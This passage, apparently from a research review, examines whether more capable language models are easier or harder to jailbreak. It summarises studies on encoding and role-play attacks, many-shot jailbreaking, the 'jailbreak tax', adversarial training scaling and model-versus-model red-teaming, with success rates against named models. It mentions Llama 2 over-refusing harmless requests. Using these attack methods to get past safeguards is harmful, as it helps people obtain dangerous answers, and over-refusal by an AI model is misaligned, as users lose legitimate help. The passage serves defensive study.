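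## Do other attacks also benefit from the model's own skill?

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a skill that developers want models to have, and Anil and colleagues suspected that larger models are more vulnerable because they have more of that skill. The same could be true of any attack that works only if the model understands it.

### Abilities that safety training doesn't cover

Alexander Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call the general problem mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read many languages, formats and notations from the enormous and varied text used in its initial training. Safety training uses far less data, with less variety, so the model may understand a request in a form that safety training never included and answer it like any other instruction.

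This predicts that some attacks will work only on capable models. Such an attack succeeds only if the model can follow the disguised request and has not learned to refuse it in that form. A weak model can't follow the request, so the attack fails even if the model hasn't learned to resist it.

Alexander Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' safety tests. They labelled every reply by hand as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear. The "unclear" label included replies from models that hadn't understood the request. The table shows the results for requests disguised with a common text encoding.

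| Model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, had by far the lowest attack success rate, probably because it couldn't read the encoding. It also failed to answer a harmless request encoded the same way.

Role-play attacks showed the opposite pattern. The two that worked best on GPT-3.5 Turbo each succeeded 97% of the time on that model, but only 75% and 50% of the time on GPT-4. Claude v1.3 resisted role play almost completely, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless request presented this way. An attacker who could try all the methods would have found at least one that worked for each request on all three models, so capability seems to have changed which attacks worked more than whether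 any did.

A rate of 34% measured on 32 requests has a margin of error of about 16 points, which is far too small to explain the difference between 0% and 91% unclear replies. The comparison is weaker as evidence about the effect of model size, because OpenAI had also given GPT-4 more safety training. Alexander Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

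They conclude that scaling alone won't solve the problem, because each new ability gives attackers another way to write a request. They argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't read an encoding can't block a harmful request written in it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the idea of mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

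Many-shot jailbreaking only partly fits this account. A prompt with hundreds of harmful exchanges is unlike most safety training data, but if that were the whole problem, adding such prompts to the training data should solve it. This worked for Ackerman and Panickssery on prompts no longer than those in their training data. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, the attack still succeeded after such training but needed more examples.

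### Why the best difficulty rises with capability

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, used examples in the prompt to teach models an encoding and found that the strongest attacks tended to be on the more capable models of a family. They suggest that a model outputs nonsense if the encoding is too hard for it, and recognises the request and refuses if the encoding is too easy. The attack works best at a difficulty in between, which rises as models become more capable.

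A test at a single difficulty can therefore mislead. A weak model will look safe against a hard disguise because it can't follow the request, while a strong model may recognize an easy disguise and look safe even though a harder one would have worked.

The evidence for the trend is limited. Huang and colleagues compared difficulty levels on only 35 requests. Google's Gemini models didn't fit the pattern, because the attack kept working better on them as the disguise became easier. In the main results on HarmBench, the attack succeeded slightly less often on GPT-4o (59%) than on the smaller GPT-4o mini (64%).

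Huang and colleagues also doubt that mismatched generalisation is the cause. They suggest that following a difficult disguise uses so much of a model's limited computation that the model gets worse at everything else, including recognising harmful requests. To support this, they found that scores on a general knowledge test fell steadily as the disguise got harder. But a hard disguise would presumably lower those scores under either explanation, so the drop doesn't show which one is right.

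Weak models can look safe for the same reason in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. *ASPI* (2026) found that low attack success on weak agents often reflected their limited ability to do tasks at all, while capable agents ranged from very robust to very vulnerable. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against the small GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4. Limited ability in Nano and better protection in GPT-5.4 could explain these results, but the figures alone can't confirm it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a large public competition and concludes that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability.

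### What a jailbreak costs the answer

A disguise that is hard to follow may also make the model's answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and defined it as

jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A_J) / A₀

Here A₀ is the model's normal accuracy and A_J is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken. A tax of 0.25 means that A_J is a quarter below A₀.

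Checking the accuracy of harmful answers requires expertise, and researchers rarely have a version of the model without safety training for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by training or prompting models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbreaking them. The eight attacks they tested reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. Many-shot attacks with 50 to 200 examples reduced it only slightly, but against Llama 3.1 70B they obtained answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions.

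Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For most attacks, the tax was about as high in the largest model as in the smallest. It also did not rise consistently as the mathematics got harder.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the tax shrinks as models become more capable. The researchers, all at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed systems, while earlier studies had relied mainly on academic attacks. The harmless test questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and other sciences. For each combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined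 attacker would.

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost an average of 7.7%. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The benchmarks are ordered by how much reasoning improved normal accuracy, from about 1 point on WMDP Bio to 25 on GPQA Diamond.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
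|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (hazardous biology) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |

The models in between have average losses of about 24% (Sonnet 4), 19% (Sonnet 4.5) and 12% (Opus 4.5), calculated from their published scores. Opus 4.6 without the extra thinking has an average loss of about 11%, so the final drop, from 11% to 7.7%, came from letting the same model think for longer.

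Guessing probably hides some of the difference between models. WMDP Bio has four options per question, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If we count only accuracy above that level, the loss for Haiku 4.5 rises from 33% to 47%, while the loss for Opus 4.6 rises only from 2% to 3%.

### Exceptions and harder tasks

The loss shrank at every step up in capability on three of the five benchmarks. On VCT Text it was slightly larger for Sonnet 4 (34%) than for the weaker Haiku 4.5 (32%). The bigger exception is CloningScenarios, where maximum thinking raised the normal accuracy of Opus 4.6 from 75.8% to 97.0% but its jailbroken accuracy only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the relative loss grew from 17% to 25%. Without this benchmark, the average loss for Opus 4.6 would be about 3.5%. The normal scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions,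 each worth about three percentage points.

Losses also tended to be larger on tasks that need more reasoning. The average loss across models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that complex jailbreaks use some of the reasoning capacity the model needs for the task, and that small errors then compound over several steps. They didn't test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways. Haiku 4.5 had high losses on every benchmark, apparently because it often failed to understand the disguised question.

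A preliminary test on longer tasks showed a much larger loss in performance. A version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals worked as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating some of the work to other agents. Its normal score was 58.6%, and nine jailbreaks cut it by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The largest loss came from the only attack in the collection that the researchers class as many-shot, although it also uses another technique. By contrast, Nikolić and colleagues measured a small loss from many-shot attacks on single questions.

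The 40% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers had to adapt attacks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker might adapt them better and lose less. But the agents followed the attacks' instructions only part of the time, and following them fully might have made the loss larger.

### Can both studies be right?

The two studies may disagree about capability because they tested different ranges of it. On WMDP's biology questions, the three Llama models normally scored between 69.5% and 82.8%. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in Zhu and colleagues' study, scored 82.2%. The Llama scores therefore end roughly where the Claude scores begin, and the tax may start to fall only above that level.

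The two studies also tested different attacks. In Nikolić and colleagues' study, the attacks that reduced accuracy most use a second language model to rewrite the prompt. If rewriting loses or distorts part of the question, a better target model can't recover it. In Zhu and colleagues' study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and capable models were much better at reading it. That skill, which makes models vulnerable according to the mismatched generalisation explanation, also keeps their answers accurate.

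The two papers also measure accuracy differently. Nikolić and colleagues count only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, while Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all questions. If a model refused a harmless question because the jailbreak looked suspicious, the refusal would therefore count as lost accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' measure. Their trend also comes from one company's models, and they leave replication on other families to future work.

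### What "more resilient" means

In one section of their paper, Zhu and colleagues try to explain why more capable models are "more resilient to jailbreaking". They mean that the models' answers stay accurate under attack, not that attacks fail more often, so the finding is worse for safety than the phrase suggests. Their main experiments use harmless questions, so they don't measure whether a jailbreak gets a model to comply with a harmful request.

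In a separate test, most of the jailbreaks failed to get past the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous exchanges about biology. But the strongest attack got past them in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy under that attack. An average over 28 jailbreaks therefore overstates how much accuracy the best-equipped attackers would lose.

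### Harm per successful jailbreak

A simple way to combine success rate and answer quality is

expected harm per attempt = P(jailbreak succeeds) × (harm if it succeeds)

A successful jailbreak can do more harm when the model is more capable, even if attacks succeed no more often. Averaged over the five benchmarks, jailbroken Haiku 4.5 answered 41% of questions correctly and jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking answered 76%. If harm were proportional to accuracy, the success rate against Opus would have to be just over half the rate against Haiku for expected harm to be equal. Most of the difference in accuracy comes from Opus losing less accuracy when jailbroken. If it had lost a third, as Haiku did, it would have answered about 56% correctly. Jailbroken Opus also outscored non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark.

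Harm probably isn't proportional to accuracy on single questions, because dangerous projects involve many steps. If a project required five correct answers in a row, and each answer were independent of the others, a model with 41% accuracy would succeed about 1% of the time and one with 76% accuracy about 25% of the time. However, the agentic test showed larger losses, so accuracy on single questions may overstate what a jailbroken model can do over a long task.

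*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found a similar pattern in open models. With safeguards in place, the dangerous capability that users could reach stayed roughly constant with model size, because refusals improved along with knowledge. After the researchers removed the safeguards, this capability grew with size. Removing safeguards from an open model differs from jailbreaking it with a prompt, but in both cases users can get more dangerous knowledge from a larger model once its refusals fail.

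How well a model resists attack depends heavily on its developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were broken for under $300 each. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy) should not rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers much worse.

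## Does a larger model resist attacks better?

If a successful jailbreak does more harm on a more capable model, it matters whether such models are also harder to jailbreak. Researchers have studied this mostly by attacking models of different sizes from the same family. Larger models often resist attacks better after safety training, but without it the effect of size is inconsistent. Almost all of this evidence comes from attacks with short prompts. For many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable.

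### Human attackers against three model sizes

In an early study, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 online workers to try to get Anthropic's models to say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts, mostly in conversations of one to four turns. The models had 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types:

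- A plain language model, with one example conversation in its prompt so that it would act as an assistant.
- A prompted model, with 14 example conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- A model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and kept the two that a second model scored as least harmful.
- A model trained with reinforcement learning to write replies that the second model would score highly.

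The second model learned to score harmfulness from the workers' judgments about which of two replies was worse. The researchers also used its scores to measure how well the attacks worked. By that measure, models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling gave the most protection overall, though reinforcement learning matched it at 52 billion parameters.

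The workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. One reason for the disagreement may be that reinforcement learning had trained the models to get good scores from the same scorer that was later used to evaluate them. The scorer also had as many parameters as the model it trained, so the largest model may have been trained with the best scorer. But the workers' ratings are subjective. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among all four raters was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

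The 14 examples of good behaviour hardly helped models of any size. Wei and colleagues' In-Context Defense may have worked better because its examples showed an assistant refusing harmful requests, rather than behaving well in general.

### Size without safety training

Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is an open research family whose models were all trained on the same text.

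Most of their tests concern classifiers, which sort a text into one of two categories. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of each of six tasks:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful: in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful?
- Harmless: in which of two conversations is the assistant less harmful?
- PasswordMatch: are these two strings the same?
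- WordLength: is the first word longer than the second?

They ran only the first four on Qwen2.5. A seventh test, StrongREJECT, measures whether a chat model refuses harmful requests.

All three attacks add a short string of text, usually meaningless, after the input. The simplest tries random strings until one works. GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, uses the model's internals to find changes to the string that make the wrong answer more likely. BEAST builds its string one token at a time and doesn't need access to the internals.

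Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This let them distinguish weak robustness from weak ability. On Harmless, the smallest Pythia model was right only about 59% of the time without any attack, and the largest about 69%. If they had counted every wrong answer as a success, even an attack with no effect would have had a success rate of about 41% on the smallest model and 31% on the largest.

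They applied the same rule to StrongREJECT, testing each model only on requests it had refused before the attack. The smallest Qwen model refused about 56% of the requests and the largest about 98%. The smallest model was therefore tested on fewer requests, probably the most obviously harmful ones. This would make it look more robust than it is, so the test may understate any benefit of size.

Among the classifiers, the effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the result for Helpful was unclear.

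Even where size helps, making a model much more robust requires making it far larger. In a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, described an earlier version of the results and called the overall picture "a mess". On a task like Spam, the attack success rate had fallen from around 90% to 10%, but this took a roughly thousandfold increase in model size.

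Reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning, show a similar inconsistency. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that, as far as the researchers know, had no adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. One attack, which inserts sentences into the text, succeeded more often as model size increased.

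Howe and colleagues found their clearest trend on StrongREJECT, where each larger Qwen chat model resisted the GCG attack better than the next smaller one. They think this is because the chat models had undergone safety training, from which larger models learn more per example. But the chat models were also doing a different task, refusing requests rather than classifying text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. A better test would be to attack chat models of every size before and after the same safety training.

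### What the attacker gains from more compute

The attacker's side of the experiment was more predictable. As the attacker spent more compute, the odds of success rose roughly as a power of the amount spent:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = cκ^a

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute used for the attack, and c and a are constants fit to each model. If a is 0.5, for example, an attacker who uses four times as much compute doubles the odds of success. When a is smaller, extra compute helps the attacker less.

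Comparing the compute needed to attack models of different sizes is awkward because every step of an attack runs the target model, and larger models take more compute to run. Howe and colleagues therefore divided the compute used in an attack by the compute used in the target's pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. For Pythia models, both amounts are proportional to model size, so an attack with a given number of steps uses the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size.

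On this scale, larger models were usually harder to attack, and *a* was often smaller for them. But on Spam, BEAST gained more from extra compute against larger models in both families. Attacks consistently needed more steps against larger Pythia models, but about the same number against Qwen models of different sizes. A larger Qwen model therefore took more compute to attack mainly because it took more compute to run.

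### Adversarial training needs fewer examples but more compute

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model, trains it on the attacked examples with the correct answers, and repeats the process. Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacked examples per round and trained on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. Within five rounds, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same or improved.

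Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, which Howe and colleagues call being more sample-efficient. But larger models used more compute per round and more in total, so they were less compute-efficient.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimated the size of both effects by reanalysing this experiment's data for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the method before looking at the outcomes. On Spam, the number of examples needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% fell as N^(−0.42), where N is the number of parameters, while the compute needed rose as N^0.60. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 38% as many examples and about four times as much compute.

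Four times as much compute is still a small increase compared with that of pretraining, which takes ten times as much compute for a Pythia model ten times larger. The defence used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The exponent for compute was also below 1, at 0.35 to 0.49, on the other three tasks that Canale analysed.

These exponents are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5 to keep total compute similar, so the training attacks grew stronger more gradually for the small models. Canale points out that this probably raised the compute figures for the small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but their estimated exponent is 0.25 with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to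 settle the question.

Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so those that started out more robust stayed ahead but didn't increase their lead. Larger models may therefore need fewer examples and training rounds mostly because they start out more robust, rather than because they learn robustness faster. That would weaken the explanation for the StrongREJECT trend, which relies on larger models getting more from the same safety training.

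Size had a clearer benefit when the test attack differed from the one used in training. The researchers trained models on strings added at the end of the input, then tested them with strings inserted 90% of the way through. On Spam, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model kept much protection when the string came at the beginning. A many-shot attack also places its material before the request, but its hundreds of readable examples are very different from the ten meaningless tokens tested here.

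By contrast, training on random strings, a weak attack, made small models somewhat more resistant to GCG, lowering the attack success rate from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped larger models less. In Canale's reanalysis, no model of any size trained this way got the success rate of a strong GCG attack down to 10%.

### The offence-defence slope

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much more an attacker must spend when the defender does more adversarial training. Let D be the compute that the defender spends on this training, and A the compute that the attacker then needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. On logarithmic axes, the measured relation was close to a straight line, which corresponds to

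A = kD^s

The exponent s is the offence-defence slope, and k is a constant. If s is 1, doubling D also doubles A, so the success rate stays at 2% when both double. If s is below 1, doubling both favours the attacker.

Suppose s is 0.8. When the defender doubles its spending, the attacker can cancel the effect by spending 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much. After ten doublings, the defender would be spending 1,024 times the original amount and the attacker only 256 times. To force the attacker to spend ten times as much, the defender would have to spend about 18 times as much.

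Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size they studied. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Gleave had been more optimistic in his 2024 talk, saying that a developer must double its spending on adversarial training to double what attackers have to spend, which would be a slope of 1.

The slope describes only how the amounts of compute change, not how large they are. Gleave noted that the defender was using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. This is partly because A is the compute needed to attack a single input, while D is the compute needed to protect the model on all inputs. A developer uses D once for each model, whereas an attacker using GCG as the researchers did must run the attack again for each new input. With enough attacks, the attackers' total compute could exceed the developer's.

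The more hopeful result is that, with the same compute used for defence, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues project that if this trend continues as models grow and receive more adversarial training, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

Some of the shift would appear even if larger models were no more robust. Suppose that an attack always needs the same number of steps after the same number of training rounds. Since each step and each round costs roughly in proportion to N, the relation becomes

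A = kN^(1−s)D^s

With s at 0.8, attacking a model ten times larger would take 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as much compute for the same D, because the larger model takes more compute to run. This wouldn't give the defender a lasting advantage. If the developer increased D in proportion to N, A would also grow in proportion to N, and the ratio of A to D would stay the same. The projection therefore requires a larger shift than the extra compute needed to run the model would produce alone.

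Another test by Howe and colleagues suggests that larger models have an advantage beyond the extra compute needed to run them. They gave each model adversarial training worth 0.001% of its pretraining compute and measured attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute too, which removes most of the effect of larger models taking more compute to run. Larger models in both families were still harder to attack. But the largest adversarially trained models had about 12 billion parameters for Pythia and 7 billion for Qwen, so the projection depends on the trend continuing well beyond those sizes. Gleave also argued that larger models are more valuable to exploit, which could give attackers a reason to spend the extra compute.

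### From classifiers to chat models

Classifiers are useful for this research because it is clear whether an attack succeeded, and even tiny models can do the tasks. The results apply fairly directly to the filters that developers place around chat models, but they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, in which a model has to write a harmful answer. The inputs were also short, with at most 1,000 tokens before an attack that added 10 or 25 more, so the experiments don't test attacks that fill a long context window. Howe and colleagues list the many-shot attack as an open problem.

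More recent studies of chat models suggest that the benefit of size depends on the attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three training stages of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. They used GCG, PAIR (in which a second model rewords the request) and ready-made templates. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded within ten attempts.

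| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Larger Qwen models resisted GCG considerably better, but size gave them little protection against the other two attacks. Templates also require the fewest resources of the three methods, so an attacker has little reason to use GCG.

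Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured the compute each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, it rose twentyfold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. Much of the rise for GCG comes from running the target model, because GCG runs it many times per step and the largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, since the totals also include a judge model that takes the same compute to run whatever the target. The success rates are better evidence that size helps more against GCG than against templates.

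For Tulu 3, all three attacks succeeded most often after the last stage of training. This stage used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, rather than safety training. It raised the success rate of template attacks from 67% to 90%, a much larger change than between the smallest and largest Qwen models.

Training aimed at safety can also help against one attack and not another. PAIR's success rate was 98% against the standard Qwen3 4B and 75% against a version with extra reinforcement learning for safety. But GCG's success rate was higher against the safety-trained version, at 67% compared with 36%.

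In some model families, a mid-sized model is the most vulnerable. *JailBound* (2026) reports that its attacks succeeded most often on the 14B model in the Qwen2.5 series, the 9B model in Qwen3.5 and the 12B model in Gemma, Google's open family. Comparing only the smallest and largest models in such a family would miss this pattern.

Evidence from larger models is scarce. Canale cites a HarmBench result that robustness was unrelated to size within model families, across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Canale also trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters to correct faults such as false answers and excessive agreement with users, but not to resist attacks. In a review of earlier work, Canale found no paper that directly measures how the effort needed to reach a fixed level of safety grows with model size.

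## Why do more capable models often look harder to jailbreak?

Howe and colleagues found that within a single model family, a larger model is only sometimes harder to attack. Comparisons across many families can show a clearer pattern, in which the models with the highest benchmark scores resist jailbreaks best. But those models also tend to be the newest, and their developers may have spent more on safety training and filters, so the pattern doesn't establish that capability itself protects a model.

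### When one model tries to persuade another

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of models in which one model attacked the other. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They used 22 open models as attackers and 29 targets, including commercial models such as OpenAI's o3. Because safety-trained models often refuse to help with an attack, the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers to stop refusing. The fine-tuning changed the attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, by at most four points out of 100.

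The study used four attacks that imitate human persuasion. In PAIR and TAP, the attacking model repeatedly revises its request based on the target's replies. In PAP it tries a range of persuasive approaches, and in Crescendo it works up to the request over a conversation. Each attack made 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. An attack counted as successful on a request if at least one attempt worked. For each pair of attacking and target models, the researchers kept the result of the most successful attack.

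Models' average success rate as attackers rose roughly linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success rate correlated most strongly with scores on the social science parts of the test, such as psychology, and less with scores on science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight, though they note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

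Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. They measured a target's vulnerability as the highest success rate that any attacker reached against it. This rate fell gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and rapidly above it. The fitted curve has an R² of 0.83, so it accounts for 83% of the variation in vulnerability between targets.

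That figure leaves out four early Llama models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B, which were much more robust than expected from their scores. Excluding them makes the curve fit better because they fit it worst. They also show that a developer can make a weak model hard to jailbreak. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's safety training made it refuse too much, including some harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B had adversarial training. Llama 3.1 8B follows the general trend even though it is the same size as Llama 3 8B and has almost the same MMLU-Pro score (0.41 and 0.40), so neither size nor capability can explain why only Llama 3 8B is an outlier.

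### The gap as a formula

Panfilov and colleagues also model the success rate as a function of the capability gap between attacker and target. They convert every score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and define the gap as

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

where a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and t is the target's. They then fit a straight line to the log-odds of a successful jailbreak:

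ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = kδ + b

On an ordinary percentage scale, the line for attack success rate (ASR) becomes an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. The median values across targets are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so doubling the target's odds of answering a benchmark question correctly divides the odds of a jailbreak by 2^1.73, or about 3.3. When attacker and target have the same score, the attack succeeds on about 31% of requests.

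The researchers use this curve to forecast how often human attackers will succeed against future models. They assume a human attacker would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. The table gives the success rates predicted from the median curve.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 89% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% |

The fall from 11% to 0.7% comes from only a four-point difference in the target's score. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score mean large differences in log-odds, so even a few questions with wrong answer keys could change the forecast considerably.

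The assumed human score is also a doubtful measure of attacking skill. A benchmark of academic subjects would underrate a persuasive person who knows little physics. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn from one attempt to the next and apply what they discover to other requests, which their four attacks don't fully reproduce. Stronger attacks shifted the fitted curve in the attacker's favour, so a better attack would change the forecast.

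### Why the fit can't isolate the target's capability

Panfilov and colleagues fit a separate line for each target, using all the models that attacked it. For a single target t never changes, so we can rewrite the formula as

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = k ln(a / (1 − a)) + [b − k ln(t / (1 − t))]

The slope k therefore comes only from differences between attackers. The target's score affects only the term in square brackets, and a change in safety training would affect that term similarly. The forecast changes the target's score while holding the attacker fixed, so it assumes that raising the target's log-odds by one unit has the same effect as lowering the attacker's by one.

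The best evidence for that assumption is that the curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted results for the commercial reasoning models, which the researchers had left out of the fit. But those models may also have had more safety training than the Qwen models. In general, suppose that the log-odds of a jailbreak depend on capability C and safety training S:

ln odds = α + βC + γS

If developers give more capable models more safety training, so that S rises by η for each unit of C, a researcher who ignores S will measure a slope of β + γη instead of β, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. In an invented example where β is 0.5, γ is −1 and η is 0.8, capability by itself makes a model easier to jailbreak, but the measured slope is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so more capable models look harder to jailbreak.

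To address this problem, Panfilov and colleagues considered giving models of different capability the same safety training before attacking them, but decided that it would be prohibitively expensive and unlike what developers do. They suggest that the computing power spent on safety training might be a better measure of a target's defences than MMLU-Pro, but developers rarely disclose it.

Some details of the tests may also have made the commercial models look better:

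- The researchers didn't run PAP or Crescendo on these models, and they ran TAP only with the strongest attackers. PAP tended to do relatively well against the better-protected open models, so the missing tests might have found higher success rates.
- The commercial models' MMLU-Pro scores came from the developers or an outside testing service, while the researchers tested the open models themselves and had them answer without reasoning first. If the outside tests allowed reasoning, they probably exaggerate the gap.
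- Every target received the same safety instructions in its prompt, which Meta had written for Llama 2. A more capable model may follow such instructions better, but this advantage would disappear for a customer who left them out.

The study's findings about attackers are more convincing, because each target's safety training stays the same while the attackers vary. They also matter in practice, however a target's robustness arises, because existing systems face a stronger potential attacker whenever someone releases a stronger open model.

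The trends also held on ClearHarm, a second set of requests that are all unambiguously harmful. PAIR's success rates were substantially higher on ClearHarm than on HarmBench, but they rose similarly with the attacker's capability. This relation to capability therefore seems less sensitive to the choice of requests than the success rates themselves.

### The attacker's skill and the target's own

In these experiments, the attack relies on the attacker's skill at persuasion, which doesn't improve when the target is replaced with a more capable model. Many-shot attacks are different because a more capable target may learn more from the same examples.

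In simplified form, the log-odds of success for the two kinds of attack are

persuasion: kA − d(T)

many-shot: g(n, T) − d(T)

Here A is the attacker's skill, T is the target's capability, n is the number of shots, d is the target's resistance and g is the effect of the examples. If resistance grows with capability, a fixed attacker does worse against a more capable target, but the many-shot attack does worse only if resistance grows faster than the effect of the examples. So which model looks safer can depend on the number of shots, as it does when power-law curves cross.

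Panfilov and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models tended to need fewer shots. Persuasion in ordinary language probably requires little more ability from the target than even a small chat model has. Attacks that disguise a request in a way that is hard to decode are more like many-shot attacks, which also depend on the target's ability.

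### A correlation cited in opposite directions

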